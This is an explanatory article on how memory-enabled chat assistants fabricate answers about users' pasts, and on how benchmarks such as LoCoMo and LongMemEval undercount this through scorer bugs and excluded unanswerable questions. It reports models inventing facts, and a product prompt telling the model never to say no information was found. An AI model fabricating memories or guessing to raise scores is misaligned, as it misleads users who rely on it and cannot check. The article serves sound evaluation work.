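# Measuring fabrication on questions a language model's memory cannot answer

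## What happens when a memory system is asked something it was never told

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a long-term memory feature that carries information from one conversation into later ones. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June, the assistant can leave out the almonds. Users can also ask direct questions about their own past, such as the name of a hotel or how often they see a doctor. If the earlier conversations never contained the answer, the assistant should say that it has no record, but sometimes it gives a specific answer anyway. Researchers call this a hallucination, a confabulation or a fabrication, and they measure how often it happens by asking questions whose answers are not in the conversations.

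### Why a chat model needs a separate store

A large language model, the program that generates text in a chat assistant, learns during training and does not change while people use it. In a conversation, it can draw on that training and on its context window, the text it reads before writing each reply. When a new chat starts, the window contains no text from earlier chats. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its assistant without memory a "stateless chat interface."

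The obvious remedy, pasting every old conversation into the context window, can work for someone with a few short chats but works less well as the history grows. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, tested this with histories of about 115,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it read only the relevant sessions and 61% when it read the whole history. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. Other objections depend less on how well a model reads. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a longer window does not persist between sessions, offers no way to delete a particular fact, and requires computation that grows with the square of the context length.

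Developers therefore keep records of past conversations outside the model, in a memory store that the system searches when it receives a new question.

### From conversation to answer

The common design writes facts into the store, retrieves the entries closest to a new question, and has a model generate an answer from them. It goes by the name retrieve-and-generate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, express the process as a chain of functions. With $D$ for the conversation history and $q$ for the new question, and with the symbols slightly simplified:

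$$M = U(E(D)), \qquad r = R(M, q), \qquad y = A(r, q)$$

$E$ extracts facts from the history $D$, and $U$ updates the store with them to produce $M$. $R$ retrieves the entries $r$ that best match the question, and the assistant's model $A$ writes the answer $y$. Only the first step uses $D$, so the model answers with the question and the retrieved entries, and usually nothing else from the history.

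Suppose a user asks for help with sleep and mentions in passing their fortnightly therapy sessions with Dr. Smith. The system writes to memory in two steps. First, an extraction step, usually a language model with a suitable prompt, picks out what seems worth keeping. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical outputs of this step, a set of facts in the form entity, attribute, value (Dr. Smith, frequency of visits, every two weeks) and a running summary of the session. An update step then compares the new facts with the old ones. In the memory system that *Mem0* (2025) describes, this step fetches the stored entries most similar to each new fact and checks the fact against them, partly to avoid saving duplicates.

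Users direct very little of what an assistant remembers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT data of 80 volunteers. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but they would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result. Most people, then, have only a rough idea of what their assistant has stored.

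**Retrieval.** An embedding model turns each stored entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same for the question. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_m}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_q \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_m \rVert}$$

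Here $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the vector for the question and $\mathbf{e}_m$ the vector for a stored entry. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The system scores the entries, sorts them and keeps the top $k$, where the developer chooses $k$ in advance. In the standard design that Ahuja and colleagues describe, $k$ is 10. Many systems add other signals, such as matching words or dates, but still produce a ranked list.

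**Generation.** The system places the retrieved entries and the question in the model's context window, and the model writes a reply. If the question is "How often do I see Dr. Smith?", the entry about fortnightly sessions should rank near the top, and the model only has to restate it.

### Why retrieval comes back with something

Now the user asks, "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" No Dr. Johnson appears anywhere in the past conversations.

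Top-$k$ retrieval with $k = 10$ returns the ten highest-scoring entries in any store that holds at least ten, whether the best one scores 0.9 or 0.1. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *REMORA* about every retrieval signal in their memory assistant. Each signal returns its best-ranked candidates even when the user asks about something the assistant never captured, because ranking functions aren't designed to return nothing.

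The Dr. Johnson question comes from LongMemEval, and there is a public record of an attempt at it by Hindsight, a memory system from Vectorize. Hindsight used more than embeddings to retrieve 72 memories. The first six are about Dr. Smith. The seventh is about the user's wish to visit Skydeck Chicago in the daytime, and a later one is about caring for newborn kittens.

The kitten entries probably do little harm, since no model is likely to mistake them for a doctor's appointment. The Dr. Smith entries are more dangerous because they match the question on almost everything (the same user, a doctor, a repeated visit, a frequency) except the surname. Jawaid and colleagues observe that embeddings place rare proper nouns poorly, and even with common surnames, a one-word difference can be outweighed by everything else the two sentences share. A minimum score would filter out the kitten entries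 but would be much less likely to exclude the Dr. Smith entries, which really are close to the question.

The model receives a question about one doctor and a fact about another, and nothing in the basic pipeline checks whether the fact answers the question. The model can still write "I don't know", and often does, so Ahuja and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say the standard design "always answers". But the design has no separate step that can end in "not known", with a rule for when it should. Some newer systems add one. Without it, the outcome depends on how the model handles a poor match. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested general question answering with retrieved text and found that every model it tested hallucinated in many cases where the text was not enough to answer from. Those models are now old, and the questions were not about a user's private life, but the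 situation is the same.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant faced with the Dr. Johnson question has roughly four options.

| Response | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A specific answer that the history does not support | "You see Dr. Johnson every two weeks." |
| Abstention | A response that declines to give the fact because memory does not support one | "I have no record of how often you see Dr. Johnson." |
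| Premise correction | A response that identifies the question's assumption as unsupported, often adding the related fact | "You haven't mentioned a Dr. Johnson. You have mentioned seeing Dr. Smith every two weeks." |
| Vague hedge | A response that neither gives a specific answer nor clearly declines | "You seem to see Dr. Johnson fairly regularly, though it may vary." |

The fabricated answer in the table takes its frequency from the stored information about Dr. Smith. It looks well founded because anyone who opened the store would find "every two weeks" there. A model can also fabricate an answer without drawing on any stored information. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many siblings the user has, where retrieval returns no entries and the model still answers that the user has two.

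Plain abstention is safe, but it does not correct the user's mistake. Someone who has mixed up two names learns only that the assistant lacks the answer. The premise correction is more useful because it shows where the mix-up probably lies. The hedge is awkward because it gives no number that could be false but still confirms that the visits take place, which the history does not support.

Reading thousands of such responses by hand is slow, so evaluators usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that labels another system's responses. The judge typically receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

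Hindsight answered the Dr. Johnson question with a premise correction much like the one in the table, and the judge marked it correct even though the session frequency it gave was out of date. In the full LongMemEval history, the user first describes the sessions as fortnightly and later as weekly, a change that the simplified example leaves out. The benchmark also includes a matching question about Dr. Smith, for which Hindsight lists the expected answer as "every week".

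Hindsight did worse on another altered question. A user had talked about leading a team in a new role as Senior Software Engineer, and the question asked how many engineers they led when they had just started as Software Engineer Manager, a job they had never mentioned. Hindsight answered that the user led five engineers in the new role as Senior Software Engineer, and the judge marked this wrong. Both the number and the job title match the history, but the response omits that the user never mentioned a manager role, so a user who reads quickly will take "five" as the answer to the question they asked.

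### Answerable means answerable from the history

A question is answerable when the conversation history contains the answer, or enough to work it out, and unanswerable otherwise. Wu and colleagues use this standard in LongMemEval, which tests abstention by checking whether a system recognises questions about information the user never mentioned. They made 30 such questions by adding a false premise to ordinary ones, for example by changing Dr. Smith to Dr. Johnson.

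An answer is a fabrication if the system had no basis for it, even if the answer happens to be true. The user may well have a dentist called Dr. Johnson who never came up in a chat, and "every six months" might even be correct, but the system would have been right only by luck.

A fact can be missing from the memory store even though the user mentioned it, because extraction discards a lot. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer memory system, compares the company's first version to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants in August 2024 and found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as a chat went on, while Coze often failed to record things that users mentioned only indirectly.

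Suppose the extraction step had dropped the remark about fortnightly sessions. "How often do I see Dr. Smith?" would still be answerable from the conversation history, so a system that declined to answer would have failed, even though declining was the best response available with that store. A store can also contain a false memory of a Dr. Johnson whom the user never mentioned, and an answer that repeats it accurately is still a fabrication. Using the history as the standard also lets an evaluator compare systems, because two systems given the same conversations will build different stores, and the comparison only works if the set of unanswerable questions is the same for both.

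### Why the user may not notice

If an assistant invents a fact about a user's past, the user can't check it in a reference work, as they could the population of Peru. Jawaid and colleagues, whose assistant is meant for people with memory loss, argue that the only other check is the user's own recollection, whose gaps the assistant is meant to fill. They consider a fluent invention of this kind a corrupted memory, and worse than a poor answer.

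Users can easily catch a fabricated answer about their own lives when they remember the facts. Someone with a good memory who has never met a Dr. Johnson will spot the error at once, as will anyone told the wrong number of siblings. But people often ask an assistant about their past because they have forgotten the detail, and then they are less likely to question a plausible answer. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds a social reason. When one party has a searchable archive and the other has only fallible recollection, people tend to accept the archive's version of what happened.

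Some products let users inspect the assistant's memory. ChatGPT has a memory summary and sometimes lists sources beneath a response, but OpenAI cautions that the summary can omit things and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a reply. A user who finds no Dr. Johnson in the summary therefore cannot conclude that the assistant made the visits up. They would have to search their old chats, which is easy enough for a surname but much harder for a detail they could have phrased in many ways.

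## Why one overall memory score hides fabrication

If users often can't catch an invented memory, the people who test memory systems have to. They usually publish a single number, the percentage of questions a system got right on a public benchmark. The two benchmarks they use most, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, both contain unanswerable questions. Most developers leave those questions out when they test on LoCoMo, and LongMemEval has so few that a system can fail every one and still get an excellent score.

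### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) consists of ten conversations between pairs of fictional speakers, each about 600 turns long and spread over up to 32 sessions. *MemMark* (2026) breaks down LoCoMo's 1,986 questions by type. Of these, 841 ask for a fact from one session, 282 require facts from several sessions, 321 depend on dates and times, and 96 also need general knowledge. The remaining 446, or 22.5%, are "adversarial", which means unanswerable or misleading by design. The data file lists them as category 5.

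Many adversarial questions are ordinary questions with the wrong person's name in them. In one conversation, Melanie runs a charity race and says afterwards that self-care is important. An answerable question asks what Melanie realised after the race. The adversarial version asks what Caroline, the other speaker, realised after *her* charity race. A system that overlooks the name will attribute Melanie's remark to Caroline.

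The data file records that tempting wrong answer under a separate label, but it almost never gives a right one. In *ATANT v1.1*, Tanguturi (2026) counted 444 adversarial questions with an empty answer field. A person reading the file can work out that the right response is to decline, but software that compares each response with a reference answer has nothing to compare it with. LoCoMo's own code is meant to turn each adversarial question into a choice between "not mentioned in the conversation" and the tempting wrong answer, but the formatting step fails because it tries to read the wrong answer from the field that the released file leaves out. The scorer then counts only two phrases as a refusal, "no information available" and "not mentioned".

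That rule is too narrow even when the code runs. The answer "It was Melanie who ran the race, and she said self-care was important" usefully corrects the question's false premise, but it scores zero because it contains neither phrase. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) used an even narrower rule, giving credit only for "no information available".

### What an empty answer field does to a score

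In *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)*, the developer Jack Arturo explains that the LoCoMo score of 90.53% previously announced for his memory system, AutoMem, was wrong. The evaluator checked whether the system's response contained the reference answer. For category 5 the reference answer was an empty string, and by the usual programming convention every piece of text contains the empty string, so AutoMem scored 100% on those questions regardless of its responses.

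Arturo then had GPT-4o judge the category. It passed 427 of the 446 responses (95.7%), and the score for the whole benchmark came to 1,739 of 1,986 (87.6%). AutoMem therefore got 1,312 of the 1,540 answerable questions right (85.2%). On these figures, the bug had inflated AutoMem's score by only 19 questions, about one percentage point. It would have inflated a worse system's score far more. A system that did equally well on the answerable questions but fabricated on all 446 others should score 66.1%, but the faulty evaluator would have given it 88.5%.

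The corrected 95.7% also needs some caution. Arturo's post describes category 5 as "complex reasoning" and says the judge assesses whether a response is reasonable. A judge with no reference answer might well rate a fluent fabrication about Caroline's race as reasonable.

Tanguturi found the opposite bug in a LoCoMo script that *ATANT v1.1* attributes to Mem0's codebase. The script's comparison function returns "no match" whenever the reference answer is empty, so it marks both correct refusals and fabrications as wrong, whereas the other evaluator marks both as correct.

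### Why developers left the questions out

These bugs make the vendors' main reason for dropping category 5 easier to understand. The *Mem0* paper, from the company of the same name, excluded it because "ground truth answers were unavailable". *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, by Mem0's competitor Zep, disputed nearly everything else about Mem0's evaluation but agreed on this point and called the category unusable. The category was more or less unusable with the released file and a string-matching scorer, and publishing a meaningless score would have been worse than leaving it out.

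Still, the missing answers were a smaller obstacle than they sound. According to the Mem0 paper, the system should recognise these questions as unanswerable, and an evaluator can give a judge that expected behaviour as the reference. Tanguturi's fix for the script takes five lines. The answer key for the 1,540 questions that the vendors kept was also flawed. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found 99 errors in it, including facts that appear nowhere in the conversations.

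Other researchers exclude category 5, the adversarial questions, on principle. *SAGE* (2026) studies how a system writes to memory and leaves these questions out because they test abstention instead. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives a similar reason and adds that most of the systems it compares do not support such questions. In *Agentic Context Management* (2026), the developers of the memory system Maximem Synap also distinguish abstention from memory. They warn that including or excluding category 5 changes the headline score by ten points or more, and consider this the most common reason LoCoMo scores are not comparable.

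Leaving out unanswerable questions is reasonable in a paper about one component, because questions about facts that were never there don't help much in testing whether a new extraction step saves more facts. The omission is harder to defend when the score describes a whole product. A user who mixes up two doctors' names may ask a question the memory cannot answer, and gets whatever the product produces. Buyers would most want to know the fabrication rate of a system that has no support for such questions.

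Evaluations now leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions (category 5) mostly by convention. Memori Labs' *LoCoMo Benchmark Experiments* excludes them "to ensure a fair comparison with other published results", and any newcomer has the same incentive. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) calls the remaining 1,540 questions "the standard evaluation protocol", and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) adopts them "following prior work". According to *MemForest* (2026), Mem0's public evaluation code runs only categories 1 to 4, and the code for EverMemOS, another memory system, filters out category 5. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* describes LoCoMo as 1,540 questions in four categories and does not mention the fifth.

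During the dispute with Zep, Mem0's co-founder wrote that LoCoMo "explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4" (quoted by Tanguturi). This seems inconsistent with LoCoMo's own code, which has a scoring rule for category 5. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) follows the protocol of the original LoCoMo paper and evaluates all five categories.

Other recent work also scores the adversarial questions despite the missing answer field. *Route to Remember* (2026) treats the adversarial category as a test of abstention, and *CoMem* (2026) scores all 1,986 questions. *MemForest* limits its main LoCoMo scores to the usual four categories but reports results on the 446 adversarial questions separately for seven systems, ranging from about 7% to 45%.

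### Thirty questions out of 500

LongMemEval has the opposite difficulty. Nobody has to repair its abstention questions, and a developer who runs the full set includes them automatically. But Wu and colleagues wrote only 30 of them, which is 6% of the 500. A system that answers every other question correctly and fabricates on all 30 scores

$$\frac{470}{500} = 94\%.$$

The same arithmetic works for any benchmark that averages over all its questions. Let $A$ be the share of answerable questions that the system gets right, $U$ the share of unanswerable questions that it handles properly, and $u$ the unanswerable share of the whole test. The overall score is then

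$$S = (1-u)A + uU.$$

A system that goes from perfect abstention to constant fabrication loses only $u$, the share of questions that are unanswerable, from its overall score. That is 22.5 points on the full LoCoMo, 6 on LongMemEval and nothing on LoCoMo as most developers run it. The table shows what two extreme systems would score, one that gets every answerable question right and fabricates on every unanswerable one, and one that declines every question.

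| Test | Answerable | Unanswerable | Perfect recall, always fabricates | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, all categories | 1,540 | 446 | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| LoCoMo, categories 1–4 | 1,540 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| LongMemEval | 470 | 30 | 94% | 6% |
| LoCoMo, category 5 only | 0 | 446 | 0% | 100% |

Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* reports a score of 93.4% on LongMemEval, which is 467 of 500 questions correct and 33 errors. Its table has a row for each of six question types but none for abstention, because the 30 unanswerable questions, which Wu and colleagues made by altering questions of those types, are counted under their original types. Neither the score nor the table shows how many of the 33 errors were invented answers to unanswerable questions, though there may have been very few.

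The same page also reports Mem0's own run of BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories that scores abstention as one of ten categories. With a million tokens of history, Mem0 scored 52.5 on abstention and 70.0 on information extraction, which tests plain recall of facts. BEAM is a harder test, so the 52.5 can't be applied to LongMemEval, but the separate scores show that a system can be noticeably worse at declining to answer than at recalling facts.

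An overall score also depends on the share of unanswerable questions the benchmark's designers included. A system that gets 90% of answerable questions right and handles 20% of unanswerable ones properly would score 74.3% on the full LoCoMo, where 22.5% of questions are unanswerable. The same system would score 85.8% on a test with LongMemEval's share of 6%, and 90% on the usual LoCoMo subset, which has none. Nobody has shown that either 22.5% or 6% matches how often real users ask about things they never mentioned.

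Including the unanswerable questions can also raise the overall score. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo* gives 73.8% for the memory system Hebb Mind on categories 1 to 4 and 77.0% on all five, and its developers say the adversarial questions raise the higher figure. *CoMem* shows the opposite effect. Its best version gets about 48.6% of the answerable questions right but scores 38.3% overall because it declines so few of the adversarial ones. Someone who saw only the two overall scores would learn that Hebb Mind did better, but not that it usually declines when it should while CoMem hardly ever does.

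### How an answerable-only test rewards guessing

Leaving out unanswerable questions also changes which system looks best, and so what developers have reason to build. Suppose retrieval returns a poor match, and the model can either refuse or guess with probability $p$ of being right. If every question on the test has an answer, a guess scores $p$ on average and a refusal scores 0, so guessing is the better policy even when $p$ is 0.01.

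Unanswerable questions give the system a reason to decline, though only if there are enough of them. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the history does not contain the answer, given that retrieval came back with a poor match. A guess now earns $(1-\pi)p$, since it can be right only when there is something to be right about. A refusal earns $\pi$. Declining is therefore the better policy when

$$\pi > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

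For a guess with a 30% chance of success, the threshold is about 0.23. Suppose a system finds only weak evidence for 150 LongMemEval questions, including all 30 unanswerable ones, so that $\pi$ is 0.2. It would gain 30 points by declining all 150 and an average of 36 by guessing. A developer who tunes for the overall score will choose guessing, and the system will give an average of 114 wrong answers, including 30 about things the user never said.

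On LoCoMo, even a wrong guess may be marked correct, since Penfield Labs found that the usual judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers on the right topic. A guess with that chance of passing would score better on average than declining to answer, unless about 39% or more of the questions the model was unsure about were unanswerable, and the usual subset contains no unanswerable questions.

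One remedy is to give some credit for admitting ignorance on the answerable questions as well. In *Proposal*, Penfield suggests a new benchmark in which "I don't know" earns 0.10 when the answer was in the history and a confident wrong answer earns zero. A system would still score higher on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right exceeded 10%. Penfield also suggests a separate category of 400 questions that test abstention, which is more useful for measuring fabrication.

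### The Mem0 answer prompt

Developers can also encourage guessing directly, through the prompt that tells the model to answer from the retrieved memories. A proposal for better memory tests reported that a Mem0 prompt contains the words "make sure you don't say no information is found". In an April 2026 response to the proposal, markmhendrickson, who is developing another memory benchmark, called this finding "particularly damning". If Mem0 used that prompt for its benchmark runs, it was telling the model not to abstain in the same test that produced its published scores.

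The words do come from the general prompt that Mem0's software used to answer questions from stored memories. The software engineer Qin Liu reproduces it in *Mem0: How Three Prompts Created a Viral AI Memory Layer*. When the model finds nothing relevant, it is supposed to "accept the question" and give a general response. A model following that instruction would probably give the vague hedge when asked about Dr. Johnson.

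Mem0 generated its LoCoMo results with a different prompt. The appendix to the *Mem0* paper prints that prompt in full, and it doesn't contain the sentence. It requires a "specific" answer of fewer than five or six words, based solely on the evidence in the memories. It has no instruction for cases where the memories lack the answer, but it doesn't forbid the model to say so. The accusation therefore applies to the product's general prompt but not to the evaluation in the 2025 paper.

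The evaluation prompt still pushes the model towards an answer, since it requires brief, specific replies and gives no example of an acceptable refusal. This doesn't lower the score on categories 1 to 4, because every question there has an answer. An instruction to decline when in doubt could improve that score only by accident. Mem0 has since changed its prompt. Hebb Mind describes a newer seven-step version that includes verifying entities, which might catch the swap between Caroline and Melanie if Mem0's evaluation included those questions.

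### A test that a silent system would win

Testing only unanswerable questions is the opposite mistake, because a program that replies "no information available" to everything gets all 446 adversarial LoCoMo questions right but is useless as a memory. The rule in *CoMem* also accepts an empty answer, so a program that returned nothing would do just as well.

This can also distort comparisons between serious systems. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) compares ways of compressing a conversation history and excludes category 5 because that category's scoring rule rewards removing content. The more a method deletes, the less material the model has to build an answer from, and the more often it will respond that it has no information. A method that lost every fact about Melanie's race would do better on the Caroline question but fail the Melanie question. A rising abstention score can therefore reflect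 more cautious answering or only the loss of more content.

The objection is right about a test of unanswerable questions alone, and about a single average that mixes them with the rest. It doesn't apply when the evaluator reports the two groups side by side, because the damage from over-deletion then appears in the answerable results. Consider two imaginary systems on the full LoCoMo:

| | System A | System B |
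|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions right | 1,400 of 1,540 (90.9%) | 1,080 of 1,540 (70.1%) |
| Unanswerable questions handled properly | 100 of 446 (22.4%) | 420 of 446 (94.2%) |
| Overall | 1,500 of 1,986 (75.5%) | 1,500 of 1,986 (75.5%) |

The two systems have the same overall score, but System A scores more than 20 points higher on the usual 1,540 questions. Which one is better depends on the use. For film recommendations, most people would choose A. For someone with memory loss who asks which tablets they took this morning, A's made-up answers could do serious harm, though B's missing answers would be a nuisance and perhaps dangerous too.

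System B missed 460 answerable questions, either by declining them or by answering them wrongly. If it declined most of them, its good result on the unanswerable questions may come largely from a general tendency to decline. If it mostly gave wrong answers, it has a recall problem that more caution might partly hide. The false-decline rate, the share of answerable questions that a system declines, distinguishes the two cases.

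Evaluators can produce this split from runs they have already made. On LoCoMo, the category number identifies the 446 adversarial questions, although developers who skipped them will have to run them. On LongMemEval, as *DeferMem* (2026) notes, the 30 false-premise questions have the suffix "_abs" in their identifiers, so anyone with the results for each question can separate them with a line of code. Thirty questions give only a rough estimate. If a system declines 15 of them, the usual 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. A sample this small can reveal a system that nearly always fabricates, but it can't reliably rank two systems whose scores are fairly close.

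## Writing unanswerable questions and checking that they are unanswerable

LongMemEval has only 30 abstention questions, and most of LoCoMo's adversarial questions lack reference answers, so an evaluator who wants a reliable fabrication rate may have to write new questions. Writing them is fairly quick, and most of the work is checking that the conversation history doesn't answer them. If it does, the evaluator will count a correct answer as a fabrication.

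### Five kinds of unanswerable question

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they see a therapist, Dr. Smith, every two weeks, and that their 20-minute cycle to work would change if they moved. A month later, they say they have moved. An evaluator could write five kinds of unanswerable question about this history.

| Kind | Example | Why the history doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent attribute | "How much does Dr. Smith charge per session?" | The user mentioned Dr. Smith but never a fee. |
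| Near-miss entity | "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" | The user mentioned only Dr. Smith. |
| False premise | "Which sleeping tablets did Dr. Smith prescribe?" | The user never mentioned a prescription. |
| Fact that has become uncertain | "How long does it take me to get to work?" | The 20 minutes applied to the old home. |
| Topic never raised | "How many siblings do I have?" | The user never talked about family. |

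The kinds overlap. The Dr. Johnson question also has a false premise, because it assumes visits that the user never mentioned. The distinction is still useful because it affects how best to respond. The question about the fee assumes only that Dr. Smith charges one, so "I have no record of that" is a complete answer. The same reply to the question about tablets would leave the user believing that Dr. Smith had prescribed some, so a better response would point out that no prescription has come up.

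General tests of abstention use broader categories. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons why questions in one such test, AbstentionBench, may be unanswerable. They include false premises, out-of-date answers, matters of opinion and facts that nobody knows. The last two have little to do with memory, since a system with a perfect record of the conversations would face the same difficulty.

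Ambiguous questions also need separate treatment. Ahuja and colleagues built their benchmark, ENT-310, around a fictional sales team whose clients include Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems. If a salesperson has discussed both and asks for "Zephyron's revenue", the history contains two possible answers, and the assistant should ask which company they mean. ENT-310 includes 15 such questions in its answerable set. A near-miss name should differ enough from the real one that nobody would take it for a typo. If a user asks about "Dr. Smyth", an assistant that answers with Dr. Smith's schedule is probably being helpful.

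### Which kinds are hardest

A question is probably harder when the system's store contains a more plausible wrong answer. For the question about siblings, retrieval returns nothing that looks like an answer, although a model may still make up a number. For the fee, it returns entries about the right person but no price. For Dr. Johnson, it returns a frequency, which is the kind of answer the question asks for. For the commute, it returns the user's own travel time, and only a separate message about moving house shows that the figure may no longer hold.

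The published scores roughly fit this order. *EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) tested three systems on 40 questions about invented events or false premises, and they scored 80%, 97.5% and 100%. Acuña's own system, Engrama, scored lowest. It follows links between stored memories, and Acuña attributes its score to those links, which can bring up plausible but irrelevant evidence. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on facts that had become uncertain, and the average score was 1%.

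Part of that gap comes from how Jung and colleagues ran the test. They gave a system credit only if it also gave the right value before the change, and they told the model to reply with the value alone. In a smaller run of 20 conversation histories, they told the model to check whether anything the fact depended on had changed. The score rose from 0 to 41% for plain embedding retrieval and from 0 to 37% for Mem0, while the other four systems stayed at 11% or below.

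Uncertain facts remained difficult even without a memory system. Four models given only the relevant facts, with no unrelated conversation, scored between 37% and 81%. Uncertain facts are therefore the best candidate for the hardest kind. The order of the other four kinds rests mostly on reasoning, because the benchmarks use different systems, prompts and scoring.

### Altering a question that has an answer

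The simplest way to write an unanswerable question is to start with an answerable one and change a detail. Wu and colleagues made LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions this way. To write the original questions, they listed 164 attributes of a user's life, such as pets and commuting, and had a language model write a background paragraph for each. Models then proposed roughly 1,000 questions of each type. Human experts kept about 5% and rewrote most of those. A model simulated conversations in which the user mentions the facts needed to answer the question in passing, and annotators edited about 70% of them.

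An altered question keeps the natural phrasing of the original, and its history already contains a tempting wrong answer. The question's writer also knows which detail is false and can write that down. The grading prompt for LongMemEval's abstention questions, which *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) reproduces, has a slot for an explanation in place of a reference answer. For the Dr. Johnson question, the explanation could be that the user mentioned seeing Dr. Smith but not Dr. Johnson. A judge can compare the response with that explanation, but has nothing to compare it with when the answer field is empty, as in LoCoMo.

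*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for a different sort of memory. Its histories record software agents using customised websites, including an online shop and an office service desk. The questions on "premise awareness" assume something that is true of other websites but false of the one the agent used. Annotators wrote them by altering existing questions about page layouts, the effects of actions and the steps in a task. In the larger version of the benchmark, each altered question keeps the same history as its original, so an assistant that looks carefully can find the evidence against the premise.

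LongMemEval's grading prompt accepts a statement that the information is incomplete, but LongMemEval-V2 requires the response to identify the false assumption and marks a bare "UNKNOWN" as wrong. An assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would therefore pass LongMemEval's abstention questions and fail LongMemEval-V2's questions on premise awareness. An evaluator should decide which standard applies while writing each question. Requiring a correction makes sense for the question about sleeping tablets, where the history gives grounds for one, but would be unfair for the question about the number of siblings.

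ENT-310 has far more altered questions. It contains 210 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, which come in two forms. An attribute swap asks for something the salesperson never learned about a real client, such as the founding year of a company whose revenue and headquarters they discussed. A near-miss question asks about a company that never came up but whose name resembles a client's. Ahuja and colleagues planted pairs of similar names for this purpose, including Marvex Digital Marketing and Marvex Digital Solutions. Each salesperson has a separate memory, so a fact that appears only in a colleague's conversations counts as absent.

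Swapping attributes can produce an answerable question by mistake, because people use different words for the same thing. Ahuja and colleagues mention that one conversation may call a figure the "annual value" and another the "deal size". If the facts listed only an "annual value", a question about the "deal size" would still be answerable.

### Letting a known fact become uncertain

An evaluator can also leave the question alone and change the user's circumstances. Jung and colleagues call this task "Absence" in MEME, a benchmark of 100 simulated histories. They began with a map of facts and the links between them, in which medication depends on a health condition and a commute depends on a home address. In each history, the user states a fact and what it depends on, and later reports a change in the thing it depends on. With $p^*$ for the new circumstance, such as the new address, the correct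 answer $v^*$ about the dependent fact is

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi(p^*) & \text{if the user gave a rule } \phi \text{ for this change} \\ \bot & \text{if the user gave no rule} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that no answer follows from the conversations, and the reference answer is then "Uncertain". For example, one simulated user cycles to work from a district called Zaravel Heights and says they will take the subway if they move. After the move, the answer is "subway". If the user had said only that the commute depended on where they lived, the answer would be "Uncertain".

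This kind of question is easier to dispute than the others, because the old value might still be true. Someone who moves to the next street may have the same commute. MEME's users therefore say outright that the fact would change. In a run of 20 histories, Jung and colleagues removed this warning and left only the current dependency. Given only the relevant facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 59% to 19%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 37% to 4%.

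The drop may mean that the models missed an inference most people would make, or that "Uncertain" is a less obvious answer when the user never said the fact would change. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the warning, or by accepting a response that gives the old value and clearly says it may be out of date. MEME's grading prompt allows a response that acknowledges the change and questions whether the old answer still holds.

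### Fixing the facts before writing the dialogue

Labelling finished conversations works reasonably well for answerable questions, because an annotator only has to find the message with the answer, such as one where the user says they see Dr. Smith every two weeks. To confirm that the user never mentioned Dr. Johnson, the annotator has to check every message in the history. The longest LongMemEval histories have about 1.5 million tokens, which would take a person around 75 hours to read, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

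The alternative is to decide on the facts first and write the conversations from them. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a full version of this process. A program generates a fictional user's life as a list of facts, each with the period in which it is true and the channel through which the assistant learns it. A language model then turns each event into a chat or an email, and a checking step confirms that the planted facts appear in the text. Finally, the program fills in question templates from the list of facts, without using the conversations.

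With a complete list, checking for absence becomes a lookup. Let $F$ be the list of facts and $\overline{F}$ the same list plus everything that follows from it. A question about attribute $a$ of entity $e$ is unanswerable when

$$\text{no value } v \text{ satisfies } (e, a, v) \in \overline{F}.$$

The step from $F$ to $\overline{F}$ matters because a question about a user's age is answerable from a list that gives their date of birth. A computer does the lookup in a fraction of a second, however long the conversations become.

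ENT-310 and MEME also start from planned facts, and EngramaBench partly does. Acuña outlined each of five fictional people, used a model to help turn each outline into 20 conversations, and then prepared 30 questions per person, eight of them unanswerable. EngramaBench also has fields for the conversations and messages containing the evidence for each question. No message can contain the answer to an unanswerable question, but the author can record the message that supplies the tempting alternative, which will help trace an invented answer to its source.

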